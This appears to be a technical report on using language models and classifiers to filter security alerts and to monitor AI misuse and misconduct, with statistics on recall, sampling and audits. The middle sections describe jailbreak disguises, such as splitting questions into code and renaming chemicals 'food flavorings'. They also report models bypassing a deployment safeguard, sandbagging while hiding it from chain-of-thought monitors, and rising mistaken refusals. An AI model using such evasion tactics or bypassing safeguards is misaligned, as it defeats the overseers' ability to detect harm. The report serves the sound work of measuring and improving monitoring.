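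In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) report a more favourable result on a different task, detecting code smells, which are signs of poor design such as overlong functions. Their misleading prompts told the model that the code was clean and asked it to report no smell. Agreement with this false claim exceeded 90% in some cases, but fell to as little as 21% when the prompt labelled the claim as unverified and demanded evidence first.

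Some of that agreement may have come from following instructions, since the misleading prompts told the model what to answer. A checklist can direct the model to a code smell because the smell is present in the code. Evidence-first prompts may help less with a missing check, which leaves nothing in the code to find.

### Checking the notes in a separate call

The remedy that worked better splits the task into two calls. In the first, the model receives the function and the notes, marks each note as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it. In the second, it judges the function using the confirmed notes, the unclear notes marked as such, and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

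Liu and Gao compared this with three other methods on a development set, where it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 59% to 72%. Silently dropping the refuted notes gained only about 6 points, so the model seems to benefit from reading that a claim is wrong. The researchers then fixed the method and the hypotheses and ran one test on 300 new pairs:

| Model | Detection with false assurances, notes unchecked | Notes checked first | Functions gained / lost |
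|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 23 / 6 |
| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 15 / 7 |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is unlikely to be due to chance, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, both the 6-point gain and a 5-point loss of detection when the notes were true could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of calls, which matters little if a miss costs a million dollars. Even with the method, deepseek-chat missed about a third of the vulnerable functions.

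In the earlier trial, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true notes about what a function failed to guarantee. An alert is the same kind of claim, so if this method is adapted to a filter, a first call that can reject alerts may add misses. Letting that call reject only assurances would probably be safer, although Liu and Gao's test allowed it to reject both kinds of note.

The check should also run in a new conversation for each alert. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models look for errors in mathematical solutions. The models wrongly reported errors in correct solutions 2.8 to 11.5 points less often when the conversation already included a completed check and repair of another solution. Their ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones did not detectably improve, so they had mostly become more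 reluctant to report an error. A filter that checks many alerts in one conversation could become similarly reluctant and miss more dangers.

### Random errors and shared errors

Another approach is to run the same model several times on each alert and dismiss the alert only if every run calls it false. Whether this helps depends on why the model misses dangers. Suppose a single run misses 10% of them:

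| Cause of the misses | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: for every danger, each run has a 10% chance of a miss | 10% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Mixed: 5% of dangers fool every run, and the other misses are random | 10% | 5.01% | 5% |
| Shared: the same 10% of dangers fool every run | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, the three runs err independently, so the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In the last row, the second and third runs repeat the first run's mistake. Repetition therefore reduces random misses but not shared ones, however many runs the operator uses. It also keeps more false alarms, because all three runs must agree to dismiss an alert. If one run removes 90% of false alarms and its errors are random, three runs remove 73%.

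A majority vote protects less well than dismissing an alert only when every run agrees. If the model misses a particular danger 60% of the time, a majority of three independent runs will miss it 65% of the time, but all three will miss it 22% of the time.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a formula for how much information N votes contain:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

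Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the votes always fail together. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that judged answers, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of models would provide as much evidence as five independent judges.

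Studies of repeated runs disagree about how many errors are random. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a typical scan of the Python image library Pillow found only one of five target vulnerabilities, while ten identical scans together found four. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also reports that no model gave consistent results over three runs, and recommends repeated runs.

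*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a security analyser, suggests by contrast that repeated runs find few additional vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerabilities on the company's reference list that models found at least once, 85% were found in all five runs. When models judged legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), voting over three identical calls raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 0.4 points.

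The disagreement may come partly from differences in the task. A model that scans a whole project can look in different places each time, so many of its misses will be random. A filter gives the model the same alert every time, so errors shared across runs probably matter more. For example, BugLens's misses in the driver test remained after a majority vote over three runs. A false assurance in the prompt is also likely to cause shared errors, because it is present in every run.

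To measure how much repetition helps, an operator can run the filter ten times on a collection of known dangers. If the filter dismisses a danger all ten times, more runs probably won't catch it.

### Repeated runs on small test programs

Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, tested two ways of combining several runs of a model. A consistency check compares the verdicts from the runs. A reasoning review gives the model the explanations from all the runs and asks it to choose a verdict, so a real bug found in only one run can in principle still determine the result.

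With these methods, o4-mini and two open models from OpenAI kept at least 98% of the real bugs and removed at least 94.8% of the false alarms on each of three test collections. Juliet consists of small artificial programs with known weaknesses, SV-COMP comes from a competition for verification tools, and FormAI contains programs written by language models. The consistency check alone was enough on Juliet and SV-COMP, but FormAI required both methods.

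A miss rate of 2% is far below most of the rates reported for real projects, but the model may have already been familiar with some of the programs. The researchers removed identifying details from the Juliet programs, but o4-mini could often still identify them. Klieber and colleagues therefore base their claims about new code mainly on FormAI, which they labeled themselves without publishing the labels. After reading the model's explanations, they decided that a few of their original labels were wrong. This suggests the explanations can be useful, but as in the BugLens study, this kind of check could not reveal bugs that both the researchers and the model missed.

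The researchers also asked the model to write a program that triggers the suspected bug. A validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm, so a program that passes is good evidence that the alert is real. As with FIKA, a failed attempt does not justify dismissing the alert.

Separate verification has the best evidence on unseen code, because Liu and Gao fixed the method before the test, but that evidence is firm for only one model. Rewording the notes failed its test on new functions. Repeated runs did well on FormAI's unpublished labels, though the headline results don't separate the benefit of repetition from the models' own ability. Verification targets an error that every run may share, so an operator could verify the assurances first and then dismiss an alert only if several fresh runs agree. However, the benefits may not add together. When Liu and Gao used verification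 and also asked for a verdict before showing the notes, the model did worse under false assurances than with verification alone.

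## Filtering alerts about the behaviour and misuse of AI systems

Companies that run AI models monitor them for misuse, such as a user seeking help with a weapon, and for misconduct by the model itself, such as an agent deleting files nobody asked it to touch. The resulting alerts are harder to filter than alerts about code because the dangers are far rarer and people often disagree about what counts as one. The user or model behind a danger may also change tactics to avoid detection.

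### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

Suppose people hold ten million conversations with a chatbot, and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100,000 | 9,899,990 | 9,999,990 |
| Total | 100,009 | 9,899,991 | 10,000,000 |

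The monitor classifies 99% of the conversations correctly, but only about 1 in 11,000 of its flags is real. Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. A monitor with the same error rates would have flagged about 98 of the 433 Tencent alarms, and 97% of those flags would have been real. For half the chatbot flags to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless conversation in a million.

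Reviewing the flagged conversations can still be worthwhile. At 25 dollars each, the reviews would cost about 2.5 million dollars, or 278,000 dollars for each danger found. That is worth spending if a miss costs a million dollars. Reviewing all ten million conversations would cost 25 million dollars for each danger. Only 1 in 9.9 million of the unflagged conversations is dangerous, far below the cost rule's threshold of 1 in 40,000 for review.

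Some dangers cost much more than a million dollars. If a miss cost a billion, the limit would fall to 1 in 40 million, and the company would have to read everything to follow the rule. At 20 minutes each, that would occupy about 1,900 people for a year, and they would be reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

The miss rate is also hard to measure because dangers are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses less than 1% of dangers, a developer would have to test it on 299 known dangers and find that it caught them all. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, collecting that many would take about 300 million conversations, and the developer would have to find the dangers without relying on the monitor being tested. Developers therefore mostly test monitors on staged attacks, invented examples and a few real cases.

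### Dangers without an agreed definition

In biology, the same laboratory method can help to make a vaccine or a weapon, so no rule for identifying misuse is as clear as the rule that a program must not write past the end of an array. OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on an AI agent, that its policy may conflict with experts' assessments of such "dual-use" work because the experts do not fully agree.

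Misconduct by models is just as hard to define. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a user who asked the model to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch, a separate copy of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so the model rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception. OpenAI's monitor rated this severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. But this user had asked to deploy from the unreviewed branch, and another reviewer might consider the model's action part of the task.

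Some kinds of misconduct have not been defined because nobody has seen them yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes looking for unknown failures in users' responses to a model. This method needs no list of dangers, but it depends on users noticing that something went wrong.

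### How a cheap probe and a stronger classifier share the work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They defend against jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage version.

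An earlier version checked the user's request and the model's answer separately, and attackers exploited this. Some split a harmful question into pieces, scattered them through a computer program and had the model put them back together. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent without the request. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. This difference suggests that an attacker who keeps searching may find a disguise that reduces the model's abilities less.

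The new system works as follows:

1. As Claude writes, a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each word. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to give a danger score. It averages the score over recent words, so one odd word is unlikely to raise an alarm.
2. If the score stays below a cut-off, the answer goes to the user without further checks.
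3. If the score passes the cut-off, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, reads the request and the answer together.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. If the result is too high, it refuses to continue.

The probe takes little computation because it uses numbers Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

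In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal. At those rates, ten million queries would produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computing used by a single classifier that processed every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

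Dividing the system into stages accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction in computing. The first two-stage version, which used a small language model instead of a probe, needed 5.4 times less computing than the single classifier, but an updated classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The small model processed everything and used 77% of the system's computing. Replacing it with a probe reduced the system's computing by a further factor of about 8.

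The best evidence of how many dangers the system misses comes from testers whom Anthropic asked to break it, because the 0.05% refusal rate doesn't measure this. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. None found a jailbreak that worked on all eight. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts. The new system's rate per attempt is about a quarter of the old one's, but if both were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result at least this good.

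### Why the first stage needs a permissive cut-off

A danger that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 98% of dangers and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of all dangers. Improving the second stage cannot raise the total above 98%.

A false alarm in the first stage uses only a little extra computing, because the second stage can still clear the conversation. The first stage can therefore use a permissive cut-off and send on anything even slightly suspicious. This table compares permissive and strict cut-offs, again for ten million conversations with ten dangers. In both cases, the second stage wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations it receives.

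| First-stage cut-off | Dangers passed on | Harmless conversations passed on | Dangers caught in the end | Harmless conversations flagged in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive: catches 98%, passes on 5% of harmless | 9.8 | 500,000 | 9.3 | 5,000 |
| Strict: catches 80%, passes on 0.5% of harmless | 8.0 | 50,000 | 7.6 | 500 |

The strict cut-off saves computing and produces fewer false alarms, but it misses an average of 2.4 dangers instead of 0.7. For their first two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first cut-off so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks, much like the cut-offs described earlier, which were set on known dangers.

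The multiplication is correct only if the 95% applies to dangers that passed the first stage. If each stage was tested separately on all dangers, the combined figure could be from 93% to 95%. It is 95% if the second stage also misses everything the first one does, and 93% if they miss entirely different dangers.

Combining the two stages' scores works best when one stage recognises dangers that the other misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and the classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two language-model classifiers. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone.

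### Recall figures in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI also uses two stages against misuse. For ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier decided whether text concerned biology, and a reasoning model then examined the biological text for dangerous help. Later system cards also report on monitors for the models' own conduct. The recall figures come from very different tests:

| System card | What the monitor had to recognise | What OpenAI tested it on | Recall |
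|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology as a topic | Text resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 96% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dangerous help with biology | Deliberately hard cases labelled by experts | 84% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Severity-3 misconduct by coding agents | 21 real internal transcripts | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Borderline severity-3 misconduct | 63 internal transcripts | 69% |
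| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | An attack on a planted target | Attacks that OpenAI told the model to make | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Deliberately poor work on coding tasks | Work by a model told to underperform and hide it | 2.1% |

No two rows of the table measure the same thing, so it cannot show whether monitors have improved. The 96% is for recognising a topic, which is much easier than recognising a danger. The 84% probably understates the reasoning model's recall in ordinary use, because OpenAI's test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Multiplying the two figures would not give the whole system's recall, because they were measured on different material.

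A miss rate of 16% per conversation would matter less if an attacker needed many conversations. OpenAI expects someone building a biological weapon to need the model's help over weeks or months. If the monitor's errors were independent, it would miss all five of five dangerous requests only about once in 9,000 attempts. But an attacker who finds a disguise that works can reuse it, so the errors would not be independent. This is why both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests.

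The 97.6% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of the 21 transcripts, so the 210 runs cover only 21 separate cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, its true miss rate could be as high as 13%. The test also leaves out misconduct that nobody noticed, since somebody must have spotted the misconduct in these transcripts to label them.

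OpenAI also tested whether this monitor would recognise new types of misconduct, by removing the description of one type at a time from its instructions and running it on real examples of that type. The monitor rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at severity 2 or higher, but fewer than half at severity 3. At the time, people mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed more than half of the serious cases of a new type.

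Reading everything rated 1 or higher would fix most of this but take far more time. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks for the GPT-6 Astra card, the monitor rated 34 at severity 3 and about 7,400 at severity 1 or 2, so people would have more than 200 times as much to read. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI was developing a further stage to pick out low-rated cases that look new or unusual. This is a sensible use of a filter because it adds cases to the reviewers' list instead of removing them.

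### Models that can change what the monitor reads

Many monitors of model behaviour read the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. This text can reveal a plan that the model's actions would not, but the model may write it differently if it knows that someone is checking.

For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI told the model to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring. When OpenAI stated in the prompt that such a monitor was present, without asking the model to evade it, the monitor caught substantially fewer. The model wrote less, and some attacks had no chain of thought. A monitor that also read the model's actions still caught every attack.

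Reading a model's actions helps less when the misconduct is doing a job badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, because from outside it looks like an ordinary failure. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's own monitoring system, which read the actions as well as the chain of thought, caught almost none for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

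When OpenAI told the model to hide deliberately poor work on coding tasks, the recall of the chain-of-thought monitor fell to zero. This shows what the model can do when told to. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor but did not ask the model to evade it, the monitor caught about as much of the deliberately poor work as it did when it was not mentioned. OpenAI also found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

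A monitor that misses misconduct also makes flag counts hard to interpret. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI interprets this as better behaviour, and other tests in the card support that. But the monitor based its ratings on the chain of thought, which tends to be shorter and less revealing in the newer model. Missed misconduct could therefore explain some of the drop.

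A monitor can flag only the activity it receives, so coverage matters as well as recall. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The same month, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. Even a correct flag can come too late. The monitor OpenAI runs for GPT-6 Astra's customers runs alongside the agent and can pause it, but the agent may already have done harm by then.

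Monitors that read a model's activations may be a partial answer, since they don't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in December 2026 that tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors it uses in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Two accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case

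OpenAI, as described earlier, banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account without telling the police. Canadian police confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The suspect had meanwhile opened a second account, and eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI did not detect it until the police named her.

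The first account was flagged but didn't meet the threshold for telling the police, while the second was never flagged. The ban may have made matters worse in one respect, because it closed the account that staff knew to be worrying while she could continue on one they didn't know about. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports an allegation that she used ChatGPT for tactical advice before the attack. If she did so on the second account, a lower threshold for reporting flagged accounts would not have brought those conversations to anyone's attention, although a report about the first account might have led the police to her earlier.

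Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and would have referred the case to the police under the new ones (*OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). In September, British Columbia sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without that history, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

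The case is a strong reason to re-examine the old threshold, but choosing the right one also requires knowing how many other people wrote similar things and harmed nobody. The decision not to report looks very poor if there was only one such person, but if there were ten thousand, the new rules may lead to police reports about a great many people who pose no danger.

### Privacy and wrongful reports

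The cost rule can be adapted to police reports. Let p be the probability that the person will attack, M the harm of an attack, s the chance that a report prevents it, and C the cost of reporting someone harmless. When p is small, reporting does more good than harm if

p > C / (s × M)

Suppose an attack costs $100 million, a report has a 10% chance of preventing it, and a wrongful report costs $10,000 in police time and harm to the person reported. The company should then report anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking, even though nearly all the people it reports could be harmless. Most people would require a far higher chance before calling a plan credible, which supports the view that OpenAI's old standard was too strict.

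The result depends on guesses, and C is especially hard to estimate. A report might lead to a short conversation with an officer, or to an armed search of the wrong person's home. People who write crime fiction or want help with violent thoughts may stop using the service if they expect a report, and some may then get no help. If a wrongful report costs 1 million dollars instead of 10,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 10.

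Milder actions do less harm when they are wrong, so they can have lower thresholds. Sending a conversation to another classifier costs a fraction of a cent, and nobody sees the conversation. Having an employee read it costs wages and reduces the user's privacy. Refusing to answer can delay legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The increase in mistaken refusals is reasonable if the prevented help is dangerous enough, but it hinders researchers with harmless questions.

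Automated stages can protect privacy by reducing how many conversations people read. In the base-rate example, a second stage that cleared 99% of the false alarms would leave employees about 1,000 harmless conversations to read instead of 100,000. But it might also clear one of the nine real dangers. Privacy rules can also limit the review. OpenAI promises some customers not to retain their data, and acknowledges that it therefore cannot always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation.

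A missed attack becomes public, but someone a company wrongly reports may never learn what prompted the police visit. A company that hears only about its misses will tend to keep lowering its threshold for reporting people. The company can set the threshold sensibly only if the police also tell it how its reports turned out.

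## Checking the alerts that were dismissed

A reviewer notices within minutes when a filter has kept a false alarm. If the filter dismisses a real danger, nobody learns of the mistake until the danger does harm, and perhaps not even then. Operators can test a filter on known dangers, but to find out what it misses among their own alerts, they need to have people read some of the dismissed ones.

### Why the kept alerts say nothing about misses

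If a filter keeps 100 alerts and reviewers find that 40 are real, its precision is 40% whether it dismissed no real dangers or a thousand.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no calculation based only on the kept alerts can give a safe upper limit on misses that is lower than the total number of dismissed alerts. Suppose two companies have identical kept alerts, but every dismissed alert is false at one company and real at the other. Reviewers who read only the kept alerts, even all of them, find the same thing at both companies, so any formula based on their findings gives both the same limit. To be safe for the second company, that limit must allow for every dismissed alert being real.

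Reading dismissed alerts helps find missed dangers, but slowly. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns labels that language models assign to research data, notes that false positives are easy to measure because the flagged group is small. Misses make up a few percent of a much larger group, so a random sample contains mostly correct cases. Misses may be far rarer than that among dismissed alerts.

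### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients with a positive test go on to have a biopsy. If the researchers then calculate the test's accuracy from the biopsied patients alone, the result suffers from verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

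| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds no cancer | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so most of the missed cancers are probably among the 360 patients who had no biopsy.

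A correction published by Begg and Greenes in 1983 assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who weren't biopsied have cancer as often as those who were. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which gives about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. An eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which gives 50 among all 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

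For an alert filter, the top row is the alerts it kept and the bottom row is the alerts it dismissed. If nobody reads any dismissed alerts, the uncorrected recall is 100%, however bad the filter is. Researchers often overlook this problem, called verification bias, even in medicine, where it is well known. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

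The correction has two weaknesses that also affect filters. The first is that it fails if people choose which cases to check for reasons it doesn't account for. If engineers reopen dismissed alerts that seem suspicious, they will find real bugs more often than they would in the other dismissed alerts, and the correction will overestimate how many bugs the filter missed. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts avoids this.

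The other weakness is that the corrected figure depends on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the figure would have been 77%. With 1 cancer it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no misses. A single miss would have lowered that to 70%.

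### Drawing a random sample of the dismissed pile

Lawyers who search millions of documents for evidence use an elusion test. They draw a random sample of the documents their software set aside and count the relevant ones. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population. For an alert filter, elusion is the share of dismissed alerts that are real, which was about 4% in the Tencent example.

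Suppose a filter has kept 40 real dangers and dismissed 10,000 alerts, 10 of them real. Its recall is 80%, but the operator doesn't know that. If the operator audits a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts, each real one has a 97% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample misses all 10 is about 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The audit has only about a 26% chance of finding any of them.

If it finds nothing, the 3/n bound says that up to 1% of the pile could still be real, which is 100 alerts. Recall could then be as low as 40 out of 140, or 29%. Larger samples do better:

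| Dismissed alerts read | Cost at 25 dollars each | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 | Real alerts that a clean sample still allows | Lowest recall after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7,500 dollars | 26% | 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 25,000 dollars | 65% | 30 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 75,000 dollars | 97% | 10 | 80% |

To show that no more than 0.1% of the dismissed alerts are real, reviewers therefore need to check a sample of about 3,000 and find no real ones. If only 10,000 alerts were dismissed, a sample of about 2,600 is enough, because it covers about a quarter of them.

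This filter would almost certainly fail such a test, because exactly 0.1% of its dismissals are real and a sample of 3,000 would contain about three of them. A filter needs a true rate of about 1 in 60,000 to have a 95% chance of passing, so an operator whose filter only just meets the limit should expect to fail the audit.

At the costs used in this report, a pile of dismissed alerts with one real danger per 1,000 should fail the check, because that rate is 40 times the cost rule's threshold of 1 in 40,000. To show that a pile meets the threshold, reviewers would have to read about 120,000 dismissed alerts without finding a real danger, which would cost 3 million dollars. The sample size depends on the threshold and hardly at all on the size of the pile, so a check this large makes sense only for a filter that dismisses millions of alerts.

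Clean samples of the same size can support very different claims about recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a filter that selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. A clean sample of 300 from the other 70,000 shows that the filter left out at most 853 relevant sentences. A second sample shows that the selected sentences include at least 4,983 relevant ones, so recall is at least 85%. In the alert example, 300 clean reviews showed only that recall was at least 29%, because the filter had kept just 40 real dangers, fewer than it might have missed. A low elusion rate is therefore no evidence of high recall when real dangers are rare.

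Legal reviewers have sometimes overlooked this. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* mentions an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a 2% margin of error with 95% confidence. For a pile of 10,000 alerts, that margin is 200 alerts, five times the number of real dangers the filter kept. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately such samples can measure recall.

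### Reading doubtful dismissals more often

Reviewers will find more real dangers if they concentrate on the dismissals most likely to be wrong. Suppose the filter marked 1,000 of its 10,000 dismissals as uncertain, and these include 8 of the 10 real dangers. Reviewers again have time for 300 alerts, but now take 250 at random from the uncertain group and 50 from the other 9,000. Their chance of finding at least one real danger rises from 26% to 90%.

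They then have to correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each alert they read. Each doubtful alert stands for 4 alerts in the pile, and each of the others stands for 180. If they find two real dangers in the doubtful group and none elsewhere, they estimate that the pile contains 2 × 4, or 8. Without the weights, they would estimate 67 from finding 2 in the 300 alerts they read.

Measured precision can depend heavily on which cases are checked. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's measured precision for one type of prompt was 67% on deliberately hard cases and 96% in a representative sample. Sampling from separate groups can save a lot of reading when the groups are weighted correctly. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared random samples of 600 with samples of 60 from each of ten groups. Both gave the right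 recall on average, but the reported spread of the estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with sampling by group.

The operator can also read more of the alerts where a miss would do the most damage, such as those about login code, and weight the results the same way.

However, a weighted sample is least precise for the alerts that the filter dismissed with the most confidence. If the 50 reviews from the group of 9,000 find no real alerts, about 540 of those alerts could still be real. Finding just one would add 180 to the estimate. This imprecision matters because a false assurance in the prompt can cause the filter to dismiss real alerts with high confidence.

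Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on how many dismissed alerts any audit must read. Suppose an audit has to rule out 10 or more real alerts in a pile of 10,000 with 95% confidence, wherever the real ones lie, and has to pass a filter that dismissed no real alerts at least 95% of the time. It must then read at least 900 dismissed alerts on average, even if auditors choose each alert based on earlier findings. Weighted sampling can do better only by assuming that the filter's uncertainty is informative about which dismissals were wrong.

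*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the ideal scheme would sample only the faulty cases, but this requires already knowing which cases are faulty. Its method divides the cases into groups and then uses scores to guide sampling within each group, so badly calibrated scores do less harm. A simpler precaution is to use perhaps half of the reviews on a plain random sample and the rest on doubtful or high-damage alerts.

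### Planting known dangers

An operator can also plant alerts known to be real in the filter's input and count how many it dismisses. Measuring the miss rate this way takes far fewer alerts than reading dismissed ones, because every planted alert is real. If the filter keeps all of 300 planted dangers, its miss rate on dangers of that kind is probably below 1%. Reading 300 dismissed alerts and finding no real dangers showed only that the miss rate was probably below 71%.

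The result applies only to dangers that resemble the planted ones. Like the known dangers used to set a cut-off, planted dangers are probably easier to detect than the ones still hidden. A language model may also have been trained on descriptions of a published vulnerability, or it may detect a reinserted bug because the bug doesn't match the code around it. Confirmed bugs from a company's private records are better to plant than famous ones.

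Operators can make planted dangers harder to detect by rewording or restructuring them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to calculate a limit on how often such variants go undetected. The limit applies only to the method of variation chosen before the test, and an attacker may use a different one.

The planted alerts should look the same to the filter as any others, so the list of them has to be kept where the filter can't read it. The planted bugs should go in a separate copy of the code, because otherwise the test could put a real vulnerability into the product.

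### Comparing two filters

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and it can be used with two filters. Suppose filter A keeps 40 real dangers, filter B also keeps 40, and 32 of these are the same. B has then caught 32 of A's 40, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all dangers, its own 40 must be 80% of the total, so there are 50. The formula is:

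estimated total = (real dangers A kept × real dangers B kept) / real dangers both kept

The calculation requires the two filters to make their mistakes independently. If they tend to overlook the same dangers, the estimate comes out too low:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers in total | 50 | 50 |
| Kept by A | 40 | 40 |
| Kept by B | 40 | 40 |
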